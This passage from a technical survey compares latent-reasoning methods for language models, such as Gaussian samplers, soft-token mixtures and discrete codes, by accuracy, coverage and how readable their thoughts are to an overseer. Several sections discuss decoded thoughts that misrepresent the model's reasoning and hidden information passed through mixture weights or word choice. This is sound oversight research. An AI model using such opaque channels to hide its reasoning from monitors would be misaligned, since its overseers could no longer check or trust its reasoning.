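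where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, g is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer, and T is the number of latent thoughts. A right answer with g = 0.8 after three thoughts earns 1.65, and a wrong one with g = 0.3 earns 0.27.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would shift as much probability as it could to the best trajectory. Here the goal is to sample trajectories in proportion to their rewards, so the first of these should come up six times as often as the second, and two equally good trajectories should come up equally often. To train this, the researchers use the fact that the model can stop anywhere, which lets them decode and score an answer from every partial trajectory. If one more thought z extends a partial trajectory a into b, the densities are in balance when

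[R(a)/s(a)] · (1 − s(a)) · q(z) = R(b)/s(b)

where q(z) is the density of the new thought. The loss penalises departures from this balance over stretches of every length. In principle this protects a second good approach from being crowded out. But the loss covers only trajectories that the sampler actually draws, so it gives little push towards an approach that the sampler never tries.

With a one-billion-parameter Llama, Latent Thought Flow solved 37.1% of GSM8K problems, against 20.5% for Coconut and 13.3% for CODI. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama, it solved 53.1%, against 36.1% for Coconut. The CODI figure is suspiciously low, since the CODI paper reported 55.6% for a Llama of the same size and You and colleagues measured 55.2% on a released copy. The comparison gave every method the same training budget, which may not have suited CODI. Latent Thought Flow scored about 18 points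 below CODI's published result. The strongest competing method in the paper, ReGuLaR, scored 34.6% and also draws its thoughts from a learned distribution, so the 2.5-point gain over it shows a better way to train a sampler but doesn't test whether sampled thoughts work better than deterministic ones.

The paper's comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Replacing the training objective with GRPO lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 25.9%, but this also removed the loss that teaches the model to answer from its thoughts and the loss that keeps early thoughts close to written solutions. Models trained with both of those losses and one of two simpler balance losses scored 35.2% and 35.8%.

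Sampling ten trajectories instead of one raised average accuracy on three datasets only slightly, from 59.7% to 62.1%. On two of those datasets, the trajectories averaged only 1.2 latent thoughts, which leaves little room for different lines of reasoning. The researchers also report that their Gaussians have higher entropy than those of ReGuLaR and CoLaR, but entropy measures how wide the noise is, and wide noise may not change the reasoning.

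### Learned samplers and coverage

*GTS* freezes Coconut and CODI and trains only its sampler, on 20,000 problems with 32 trajectories each. On Coconut, the best of 32 trajectories raised the log-odds of the correct answer's first token by an average of 1.84, compared with 1.09 for mild dropout, and the share of problems with a substantial gain rose from 61% to 82%. Plain Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers than the learned sampler but covered fewer problems. On Coconut, the learned mean was about as large as the learned noise, so some of the benefit probably comes from a correction that would help even without randomness.

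*Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* trains the model and the sampler together in a system called SUBLAT. The system credits each thought according to how much it raises the probability of the reference answer, compared with a thought from the same step of a different question. This comparison removes the part of the probability that comes from the question alone. With GPT-2, coverage on GSM8K rose from 28.5% with one sample to 53.2% with 32. Without the balance loss, coverage reached only 44.0%.

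SUBLAT was no more accurate on a single attempt than the deterministic models trained for the same study, which scored 30.1% (Coconut) and 29.5% (CODI). CODI with well-tuned dropout reached a higher peak coverage than SUBLAT, but SUBLAT's learned sampler kept its coverage over a wider range of noise levels. For the same question, trajectories that ended in right answers had higher credit on average than those that ended in wrong ones, but calculating the credit requires the reference answer, so an overseer cannot use it to choose between samples.

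The surrogate method of You et al., which fits a Gaussian to dropout samples so that reinforcement learning can use them, raised coverage with 8 and 16 samples in all 12 combinations of model and dataset they tried. On GSM8K with GPT-2 Coconut, coverage with 16 samples rose from 49.1% to 51.6%. After training, successive thoughts within a trajectory were further apart, but the whole trajectory spanned fewer independent directions. This would be expected if reward training sharpens a line of reasoning that already works, although they measured it only within trajectories and did not compare separate samples.

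### Separating a good thought from a lucky answer

A sampled trajectory can end in a right answer because its thoughts were good or because the model got lucky when writing the answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (August 2026) distinguishes these cases by averaging over several answers generated from one fixed thought. Its thoughts are random mixtures of word embeddings instead of Gaussian vectors, but the same test works for any sampler.

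The researchers took 256 GSM8K problems, drew four latent thoughts for each, and had the model generate 40 answers from each thought. Before reinforcement learning, the variance in correctness between answers from the same thought was 0.0376, and the variance in success rate between thoughts for the same problem was 0.0244. After training, these variances were 0.0568 and 0.0043. The variance between answers from the same thought therefore rose from 1.5 to 13 times the variance between thoughts. The standard deviation of success rates between thoughts for the same problem fell from about 16 percentage points to about 7.

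Averaging m answers divides the variance from luck by m, so the trained model needs about 13 answers per thought to bring that variance down to the size of the differences being measured. When two of its thoughts were compared using one answer each, the error rate was 47.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Using eight answers each reduced it only to 43.8%. However, choosing among four thoughts using one answer each was only 3.2 percentage points worse than choosing the best one.

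Training worked better with fewer thoughts and more answers per thought. With eight answers per problem, a three-billion-parameter model reached 84.5% accuracy on GSM8K when training used two thoughts with four answers each, and 82.5% when it used four thoughts with two answers each. An overseer who can sample only a fixed number of answers must also choose between more trajectories and more answers from each. Drawing one answer from each of many trajectories makes it easy to mistake variation in the answers for variation in the reasoning.

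SUBLAT and Latent Thought Flow both sampled the words of their answers as well as their latent thoughts, so some of their gains from extra samples may come from randomness in the answers. SUBLAT compared its samples with one run of Coconut and with repeated runs under added noise, but neither comparison isolates this effect. Drawing 32 answers from a single Coconut trajectory without added noise would show how large it is. GTS avoids the problem by always writing the most probable answer.

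### Turning noise into a readable thought

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, describe a sampler without the Gaussian's single peak. Their system, FLaRe, has an encoder that compresses a written solution into eight vectors of 512 entries, and a decoder that turns such vectors back into text. A third network learns to produce the vectors from the question alone. During training it sees mixtures of noise and a real code,

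z(t) = (1 − t) · noise + t · code

and learns the direction from the noise to the code. To answer a new question, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows the learned direction to t = 1 in, typically, 20 steps. If good codes lie at −1 and +1 on a line, the network can learn to send some noise to one and the rest to the other, with almost nothing in between.

The same network then writes the answer from the finished thought. A second stage of training draws eight thoughts for each new question and keeps those whose decoded text ends in the right answer. With a one-billion-parameter Llama, FLaRe scored 55.3% on GSM8K after the first stage and 59.1% after the second. CODI scored 55.6%, and a model that writes out its reasoning scored 62.5%. FLaRe's advantage was that it had extra solutions and questions to train on.

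Ouali and colleagues tested whether the model's answer depends on its latent thought. They made a twin of each question by changing one number. For example, if Mara buys four boxes of pens instead of three, the answer changes from 28 to 40. They ran the model on the twin, saved its latent thought, and substituted it for the model's own thought on the original question. An answer of 40 rather than 28 would match the inserted thought instead of the original question. The table gives percentages for all 824 pairs and for the pairs where the model can solve both questions unaided, so the inserted thought should be sound.

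| Model | Follows twin's thought, all pairs | Follows it, pairs solved unaided | Accuracy, one sample | Coverage, 16 samples | Intermediate results readable in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 | 36.0 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 59.1 | 38.5 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7 | 91.4 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3 | 76.1 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 48.6 |

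A model that writes its steps followed the twin's steps on 97.2% of all pairs. FLaRe came close to that on the problems it could solve, but Coconut fell far short. The second stage made FLaRe's answers more accurate but weakened their link to the thoughts, as the model relied more on the question. When the researchers inserted a thought from an unrelated question, accuracy fell to 21.6% after the second stage, compared with 5.9% after the first. With no thought at all, both versions still solved about 40% of problems.

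FLaRe's coverage figures are better evidence of varied thoughts than SUBLAT's, because the model always wrote its most probable answer. Drawing sixteen samples added 11.8 points to coverage after the first stage and 7.1 after the second. Coconut and CODI, with added noise, gained 4.6 and 3.5 points. The paper's headline gains for FLaRe are larger (16.6 and 14.7 points), but they count answers read from the decoded text, which the model does not use when it answers. Majority voting on the model's own answers added 0.3 points after the first stage and lost 0.9 after the second, so a user would still need a scorer to benefit from the variety.

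### Distinct lines of reasoning or variations on one

FLaRe's decoder lets researchers count distinct solutions directly. In a trial on 10,000 training questions, Ouali and colleagues drew 16 thoughts for each question, and the median number of distinct decoded solutions per question was one. Spacing the starting noise more evenly raised the median to two. On new questions, at the start of the second stage, eight thoughts produced about 2.6 distinct correct solutions for each question the model solved. These counts overstate the variety because the researchers compared the text of the steps, so "3 × 12 = 36" and "12 × 3 = 36" would count as two solutions.

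The training data seem to matter more than the noise. Most questions in the original data came with a single written solution, so a sampler had only one example to learn from for each of them. Adding several solutions per question raised FLaRe's accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%, more than adding new questions did. Ouali and colleagues conclude that the model needs such data to learn the range of valid solutions.

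Only one example suggests that the Gaussian samplers produce distinct methods. On a problem whose answer is 840, the written solution contained the intermediate result 30, while SUBLAT's thoughts decoded to 560 and 280, which fits computing 20 × 28 and 10 × 28 separately. This shows that a latent model can depart from the written method, but not that repeated samples from it use different methods. Latent Thought Credit found that trained thoughts have nearly equal success rates, which is consistent with variations on one method, although two different methods can also succeed equally often.

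On present evidence, learned noise mostly produces variations, with some real alternatives where the training data contained them. Variations help catch slips, since a number that is wrong in one sample may be right in the next, but they help much less when every sample shares the same misreading. In CODI, half of the wrong answers recurred in all 16 noisy samples, compared with fewer than a tenth in FLaRe's decoded solutions.

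### What an overseer could do with the samples

A Gaussian sampler lets an overseer check whether answers agree and train a latent reward model to rank the trajectories, as added noise already did. FLaRe allows more because its decoder turns each sample into text, which an overseer could read or pass to an existing process reward model built on an unrelated network. The overseer could also correct a step in the text, encode the corrected solution and let the model answer from it. The twin test suggests that the answer would often match the corrected solution, but nobody has tried this as a method of oversight.

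The decoded text is an incomplete guide to the reasoning. On twin pairs where the changed number altered an intermediate result, the text showed the twin's value 81.5% of the time, and the answer also matched the twin's in 41.8% of cases, compared with 16.1% for CODI and 6.4% for Coconut. Most of the shortfall came from thoughts that went wrong after that value. A more basic limit is that the decoder learned only to write ordinary arithmetic solutions, so it would probably write one even if the vectors also carried something else.

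Decoding every thought would also cancel the time saved. FLaRe took 0.07 seconds per question when it produced a thought from noise in two steps, compared with 0.27 seconds for a written chain of thought. Producing a thought in 20 steps and decoding it took 0.96 seconds. An overseer could save time by decoding only a sample of the thoughts, but the fast settings produce the least readable ones. With a single step, the second-stage model answered 56.7% of problems correctly, but 36.6% of its thoughts decoded to a solution with the right answer. So on at least a fifth of the problems, the model answered correctly even though the text an overseer would have read was wrong.

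## Experiments with random mixtures of words

FLaRe needs a trained decoder to turn its latent thoughts into text. A soft token is easier to inspect because it is a weighted average of the embeddings of ordinary words, whose weights show which words went into it. Plain soft tokens are as deterministic as Coconut's latent thoughts, so several groups have added random noise and used reinforcement learning to train models on the resulting mixtures.

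### From probabilities to a random mixture

The basic method, soft thinking, needs no training. At each reasoning step, the model computes its usual probability p for every possible next word. Instead of drawing one word, the software averages the words' embeddings e, using the probabilities as weights:

s = Σᵢ pᵢ · eᵢ

The soft token s becomes the next input. After "3 × 12 =", it might be 0.90 times the embedding of "36", plus 0.06 times that of "34" and 0.04 times that of "38". The software usually keeps only the most probable words and rescales their weights to add up to 1. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable word, the model switches to ordinary text and writes its answer.

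*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that the context determines the probabilities, which determine the soft token, so the model cannot explore different reasoning paths. The usual way to add randomness starts from the Gumbel-max trick, a method for drawing a single word. For each word, with probability p, the software draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise ε = −ln(−ln u). It then picks the word with the highest ln p + ε. Each word is picked with probability exactly p, as in ordinary sampling.

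Gumbel-Softmax is a smooth version of this trick. It turns the noisy scores into weights instead of picking the highest:

yᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + εᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + εⱼ)/τ)

The soft token is then Σᵢ yᵢ · eᵢ. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. Their scores are −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60, and the temperature τ determines the weights:

| Temperature τ | First word | Second word | Third word |
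|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | almost 0 |

Temperature changes how concentrated the weights are but not which word gets the most weight. With this draw of the noise, the second word gets the most weight at every temperature, and over many draws it would do so 30% of the time. The top word is therefore always a sample from the model's own probabilities. If two words are equally likely, one of them gets at least 90% of the weight in 20% of draws at a temperature of 1, in 50% at 0.5 and in 89% at 0.1, so the method comes close to ordinary sampling at low temperatures.

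CoT2 (continuous chain of thought), which Gozeten and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes random mixtures more directly. Its multi-token sampling draws K words from the model's probabilities and averages their embeddings. With K = 3 and the probabilities above, it might draw the first word twice and the second once, which gives weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. This mixture has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.3 = 0.324. An overseer can therefore compute an exact probability for each mixture, as with ordinary tokens. A larger K brings the mixtures closer to the plain soft token and makes the samples more alike.

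### Following the top word

Much of the interest in soft tokens comes from the idea that a mixture lets a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They compared the model's next-word predictions when it was given the full mixture, its top word alone or its second word alone, across nearly a million reasoning steps on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The mixture and the top word gave almost identical predictions, while the second word's predictions were often as different from the mixture's as the study's measure allows.

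A reasoning model is nearly certain of the next word at most steps, so a mixture usually contains little besides its top word. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for steps where the two leading words would take the text in different directions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens to convert the activations in each layer into words. In the first two or three layers, the model developed continuations of both words. In later layers, the first word's continuations took over and the second's faded.

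Without noise, a model that reasons with mixtures of words follows the most probable word in each mixture. The next mixture builds on that word, so the reasoning stays close to what the model would write if it always chose the most probable word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same dependence on the most probable word. When they replaced a soft token (a mixture) with that word at every fiftieth step, the activations and predictions barely changed.

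Neither group trained its models on mixtures, so the results show how existing models handle soft tokens but not what models could learn from training on mixtures. The results do explain why plain soft thinking performs poorly. Wu and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and programming. They also tried two kinds of random mixture, one using Gumbel-Softmax and the other using a Dirichlet distribution, from which they drew random weights centred on the model's probabilities. Three of the paper's printed averages don't match its benchmark scores, so the table gives averages recalculated from those scores, in percent.

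| Model | Ordinary sampling | Plain soft thinking | Dirichlet noise | Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

Gumbel noise raised the average score by 3.6 to 8.1 points over plain soft thinking, but by only 1.1 to 1.6 points over ordinary sampling. The largest gains over ordinary sampling were on GPQA, a set of science questions, at 2.5 points for the DeepSeek model and about 5 for each of the other models. The experiments used GPQA's hardest subset, which has 198 questions, so five points is about ten questions. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain was about one point. QwQ did slightly worse with Gumbel noise than with ordinary sampling on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the DeepSeek model did slightly worse on the 2025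 AIME.

Without further training, smaller models did not show even this gain in later experiments. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For all three, Gumbel-Softmax mixtures were less accurate on average than ordinary sampling, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the improvement that Wu and colleagues found thus comes from restoring the randomness that soft thinking had removed, and there is little evidence that the mixture itself adds much.

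### A likelihood for the noise

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the finished soft token and used the Gaussian density to compute the likelihood ratio that reinforcement learning needs. They trained models with up to eight billion parameters this way, on chains of hundreds of soft tokens, whereas Coconut used six latent thoughts.

Zheng and colleagues object that this density does not determine which words the model should make more probable. A language model has far more words than its embeddings have entries, so different weights on the words can produce the same vector. The noise also almost always moves the vector to a point that no mixture of a few words could produce.

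Their method, SofT-GRPO, assigns the likelihood to the Gumbel noise instead. Gumbel noise has the density f(x) = exp(−x − e⁻ˣ). During sampling, the software stores every word's noisy score g = ln p_old + ε. After an update, the same score would have required a noise value of g − ln p_new, so the likelihood ratio for one step is

Πᵢ f(gᵢ − ln p_new,i) / f(εᵢ)

In the earlier example, the second word ranked first. If an update changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.18, so that noisy draw becomes 18% more likely. If the model had drawn the second word as an ordinary token, the ratio would be 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. Unlike the ordinary ratio, which depends only on the word drawn, the soft ratio depends on every word in the mixture. The rest of the method is the same as GRPO.

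This likelihood is useful for training, but an overseer cannot use it to rank trajectories. For the model that produced the sample, the density is the product of the values f(ε), which depends on the noise rather than the model's probabilities. A trajectory of very improbable words could therefore have a higher density than one of probable words. The sum of the log probabilities of the top word at each step would be a better score, because the top word is a sample from the model's distribution. This score would be much like the one for written text, although it would ignore the other words in each mixture.

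### Accuracy and coverage after training

Zheng and colleagues compared SofT-GRPO with ordinary GRPO on words, using the same 40,315 training questions. The table gives average percentage scores over five mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 averaged over 32 runs.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO on words | Pass@1, SofT-GRPO | Pass@32, words, no further training | Pass@32, GRPO on words | Pass@32, SofT-GRPO |
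|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.3 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.6 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.7 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.2 |

SofT-GRPO and GRPO had practically the same accuracy on a single attempt, but SofT-GRPO's coverage with 32 samples was about two points higher. Three of the five benchmarks are small. The seven-billion-parameter model's gain comes mostly from solving one more problem in each of two 30-problem AIME sets and one more in a 40-problem set. The researchers ran the smallest model 1,024 times on two of these sets to get firmer figures. SofT-GRPO's lead over GRPO was statistically significant in two of four comparisons. Running the GRPO-trained Llama model with Gumbel-Softmax mixtures gave a coverage of 57.3%, slightly above SofT-GRPO's, so that gain did not require the new training method.

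Zheng and colleagues also tried majority voting over 32 samples with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. SofT-GRPO reached 75.5%, against 70.9% for GRPO on words. But the model had already reached 75.4% before either kind of training, by voting over written samples. GRPO on words had narrowed the model's range of answers, and SofT-GRPO mainly avoided this. SofT-GRPO also shortened the reasoning, to an average of about 6,500 tokens per problem from 10,000 before training.

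SofT-GRPO uses a Gumbel temperature of 0.1 and mixes the five most probable words, or fewer if fewer already account for 95% of the probability, so most of its steps are close to single words. Raising the temperature to 0.25 or removing the 95% cut-off made training collapse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the broader mixtures fell outside the range of inputs the model could handle. Their best results therefore come from a method that stays close to ordinary text.

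### LEPO and DLaR

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, also draw mixtures with Gumbel-Softmax but avoid calculating a density. They treat the weights y as a target and train the model to increase

A · Σᵢ yᵢ ln pᵢ

where A is the advantage, calculated as in GRPO. With weights of 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03, a good answer pushes up the second word's log-probability most strongly and the first word's about half as much. If one word had all the weight, this would be the standard update for a written token.

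On six mathematics benchmarks, LEPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 45.3%, compared with 43.5% for GRPO. It raised coverage with 32 samples to 69.5%, compared with 67.6% for GRPO. Two three-billion-parameter models gained 1.5 and 2.1 points in accuracy and 1.7 and 2.7 points in coverage. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings on MATH500, one of the six test sets, which may slightly inflate these results. They also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that used deterministic soft tokens and could learn only through the final answer. Its accuracy was 42.8% and its coverage 62.1%, so randomness had a much larger effect on coverage than on accuracy.

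The best LEPO settings made only the first 32 or 64 steps soft, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and the model wrote the rest as ordinary text. An overseer could read and score that text with existing tools, but would miss the opening steps, where a model often commits to a method.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLaR*, argue that the noise should vary from step to step. Their method sets the Gumbel temperature to

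τ = τ_base · (1 + 0.5·u), where u = 0.7·(1 − c) + 0.3·h/ln V

Here c is the probability of the most likely word, h is the entropy of the model's probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and V is the vocabulary size. The base temperature falls from 0.35 to 0.02 during training. When c = 0.97, the adjustment raises the temperature by about 1%. At a more uncertain step, with c = 0.4 and h = 1.5, it raises the temperature by about 23%.

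In Gumbel-Softmax, a higher temperature mixes the words more evenly without making the choice of top word any more random. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe raising the temperature as increasing exploration when the model is uncertain. By the end of training, at a temperature of 0.02, the mixtures are almost indistinguishable from single words.

With a one-billion-parameter Llama, DLaR averaged 27.9% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 22.0% for LEPO, 21.8% for SofT-GRPO and 21.5% for GRPO. Coverage with eight samples was 50.6% for DLaR, 46.8% for GRPO and slightly lower for the other two. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, DLaR averaged 46.8% accuracy and LEPO 44.3%. The whole difference comes from one 40-problem benchmark on which DLaR solved four more problems, since the two methods have the same average on the other three benchmarks. DLaR's coverage was also higher, at 68.2% compared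 with 66.8%.

Removing the step-by-step adjustment from the Llama version cut its accuracy by more than six points, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in temperature. Lowering the starting temperature from 0.35 to 0.25 also reduced accuracy by more than two points, so some of these differences may be due to variation between training runs. All of DLaR's results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

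### Listing the words in a mixture

These methods appeal to an overseer mainly because every soft token comes with a list of words and weights. With SofT-GRPO, the list has at most five entries and describes the input completely. Gaussian noise, however, leaves a remainder that no list of words accounts for. Butt and colleagues use noise about a third the size of a typical word embedding, so the remainder is substantial.

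A complete list of the words in a mixture may still be a poor guide to how the model uses it. The evidence that models mostly follow the top word suggests that reading the top words in order gives a fair account of the reasoning. But that evidence comes from models without soft-token training, which could teach a model to make more use of the other words. Luo and colleagues report that their trained Llama gave its top word an average probability above 0.97 at every latent step on GSM8K, but their training curves show confidence settling at about 0.875. Even at the lower figure, one word dominates most steps. The uncertain steps may matter most, since the reasoning can take a different direction there.

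In one solution, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SofT-GRPO produced a soft token that combined "Yeah" and "No". Zheng and colleagues searched the model's output from before this training on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and did not find the combination, so the training probably created it. They interpret it as a sign that the model was keeping two branches open. It could also be a new symbol with its own meaning, and knowing which words were combined isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right. Continuing the solution from that token with only "Yeah", and then with only "No", would show whether each word leads to a recognisable branch.

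A list can be ambiguous even when each word keeps its usual meaning. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) describes a method that combines the embeddings of several tokens from a written chain of thought into one latent thought and trains the model to predict which tokens belong to that thought. With this method, "36" and "8" in one vector would be parts of the same calculation, whereas in soft thinking they would be alternatives. To read the list correctly, an overseer has to know how the developer trained the model.

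Gumbel noise gives some protection against messages hidden in the exact weights of words. At a temperature of 1, it changes the ratio between two words' weights by a factor of three or more in half of all draws, and the changes are much larger at lower temperatures. A model therefore could not reliably use small differences in weight to pass information to its later steps. It could still pass hidden information through its choice of words, as any model that writes text can.

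The closest test of whether such lists are readable is in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which examines a text diffusion model. This kind of model refines a whole block of text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. The model's leading candidates during the early passes were mostly guesses at the final words. With eight candidates per position, many of the lower-ranked ones were uninterpretable, particularly in later passes, when the model was already confident of its first choice. They were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that they carried opaque reasoning. An overseer who read only the top word of each soft token would likewise be unable to rule out opaque reasoning in the other words.

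Some methods mix vectors that are not tied directly to words. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) mix vectors from a learned set of 12,288 or 24,576 instead of the whole vocabulary. The vectors start as the embeddings of words common in mathematical text and then change during training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage with 32 samples was 86.2%, one point above SofT-GRPO, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 61.4% to 57.3%. Replacing the trained vectors with the original word embeddings lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME only from 28.7% to 28.3%, so the vectors had probably stayed close to their original meanings, though longer training could move them further away.

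### Scoring mixtures with text reward models

Overseeing soft tokens might not require special reward models like those Wang and colleagues built for Coconut. An overseer could write out the top word at each step and give the text to an ordinary process reward model. At a temperature of 0.1, that text should look much like a normal chain of thought. When the steps are more mixed, it may change direction suddenly, because the next word can depend partly on words the text leaves out.

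A scorer could also take the mixtures themselves as input. Each mixture is a set of weights over words, so any model with the same vocabulary can apply those weights to its own embeddings. The scorer would not need to share the reasoning model's parameters or learn its internal coordinates. Its scores might still be poor, since a reward model trained on text has not been trained on mixtures.

None of the studies of soft tokens described here tests either approach. They measure accuracy, coverage and majority voting, and Zhou and colleagues mention reading the top words, but only as an approximate diagnostic. A useful experiment would compare how well the same process reward model selects among written solutions and among top-word transcripts of soft ones. It would also need to check that each transcript leads to the same answer, by replacing every mixture with its top word and rerunning the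 model. If the answers often differed, high scores would be weak evidence about the reasoning that produced the original answer.

### Mixtures in training, words in use

Butt and colleagues' results suggest a way to avoid the problem. They tested each trained model with both soft and ordinary tokens, and got the best results by training on noisy mixtures and then having the model write ordinary text. Models used this way matched the single-attempt accuracy of models trained on words and had higher average coverage with 32 samples. Using soft tokens at test time did not help models trained on words. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures to broaden exploration during training and ordinary words afterwards.

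Other groups have had mixed results with Butt and colleagues' method. When Zhou and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with it, the model reached 62.3% coverage with 32 samples, compared with 67.6% for GRPO on words. Luo and colleagues found that the method had higher coverage than GRPO on one small model and slightly lower coverage on another. Both groups treated it as a latent reasoning method, so they may have tested it with soft tokens instead of the ordinary words that worked best in the original study.

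If the original result holds up, a developer could get the extra variety and still give an overseer readable text. The deployed model would write a chain of thought with a probability for every token, and existing reward models could score it. Training on mixtures might still change how faithfully that text reflects the model's reasoning, and accuracy and coverage don't measure faithfulness.

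## Training experiments: discrete codes and switching back to words

Soft tokens blend several words into one input. Two other approaches make the model choose a single code or word at some or all of its reasoning steps. In one, developers replace written steps with codes from a finite set, and the model samples a code as it would a word. In the other, the model reasons in vectors part of the time and switches back to ordinary words for the rest.

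### How vector quantization works

Vector quantization replaces a continuous vector with one entry from a codebook. An encoder network turns a piece of written reasoning into a vector h. The software then replaces h with the nearest codebook entry, e, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct the original text from e.

Suppose a codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If h is (0.8, 0.3), its squared distances from them are 0.13, 1.13 and 3.33. The first entry is closest, so the software passes it on in place of h. It would do the same for (0.9, 0.1), so the difference between these two vectors is lost.

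This jump to the nearest entry causes a problem for training. A tiny change in h usually leaves the choice of entry the same, so the training signal reaching the encoder would be zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, passes on

h + sg[e − h]

where sg (stop-gradient) tells the training software to treat the bracket as a constant. The result equals e, but the software calculates corrections as if any change in h changed the output equally. The full loss has three parts:

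reconstruction error + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β‖h − sg[e]‖²

The second part moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vectors, and the third moves those vectors towards the entry.

To use the codes for reasoning, developers run written solutions through the encoder and record which entries it selects. They add one token per entry to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to predict the codes from the question. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next code and samples one, just as it does with words. The randomness comes from this sampling, since picking the nearest entry involves no chance.

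A trajectory of codes therefore has an exact probability, as a written chain of thought does. An overseer can draw several trajectories for one question and run a beam search over them. Tree search is also simpler than with Gaussian noise, because each point has a finite number of branches.

### Token Assorted

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, used a codebook of 1,024 entries, each standing for a passage of 16 tokens. Each code can carry at most 10 bits (log₂ 1,024), less than one bit per token it replaces. Their decoder also receives a summary of the question, from which it can take names and numbers that the code doesn't specify.

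They replaced the beginning of each written solution with codes and left the rest as text. The length of the replaced part varied at random during training, up to 256 tokens. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K for three Llama models.

| Model size | Answer only | Written reasoning | Codes, then text | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.8 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 billion | 8.1 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 12.8 |
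| 8 billion | 11.8 | 80.1 | 84.1 | 19.9 |

The mixture of codes and text beat fully written reasoning by four to six points, but replacing all the text with codes removed most of the benefit of reasoning. Su and colleagues suggest that the remaining words help the model connect the new codes to what it learned in pre-training. Responses were only 5 to 8% shorter on GSM8K and 17% shorter on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. As with LEPO, an overseer could read most of the solution but not its opening.

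A later test did not reproduce the gain in mathematics. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Token Assorted on Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 60.1% on a version of GSM8K with solutions in full sentences, compared with 69.5% for written reasoning. On MATH, it scored 26.9%, compared with 35.6% for written reasoning. Token Assorted did better only on a set of science questions, where it scored 66.0% and written reasoning scored 57.6%.

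Su and colleagues also provide one direct test of sampling. In a maze where an agent must collect keys to open doors, coverage with ten samples was 62.8% with codes and 43% with fully written search traces. The responses with codes were less than a third as long. Sampling discrete codes can therefore produce useful alternatives, at least in a small planning task with a model trained from scratch.

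### Turning written reasoning into pictures and codes

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole chain of thought with discrete codes. They call their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), the first of its kind, although Token Assorted had already turned reasoning into such codes.

Building the codebook starts with rendering each written solution as an image. The encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images, compresses each image into at most 256 vectors. A full-size image can hold 2,048 tokens of text. The system then adds Gaussian noise to each vector and picks the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries. The noise makes the system use more of the codebook. A decoder learns to turn the chosen entries back into the original text, and the whole system trains on about a million solutions.

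The language model then learns to use the codes in three stages. First, Chang and colleagues freeze the model and train only small layers that translate between the codebook and the model's own vectors. Next, they train the whole model to produce a question's codes followed by its answer. The decoder keeps learning during this stage, but a stop-gradient keeps its errors from changing the language model.

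The last stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 32 sampled trajectories per question. Each trajectory earns

r = answer + 0.25 · process + 0.1 · format

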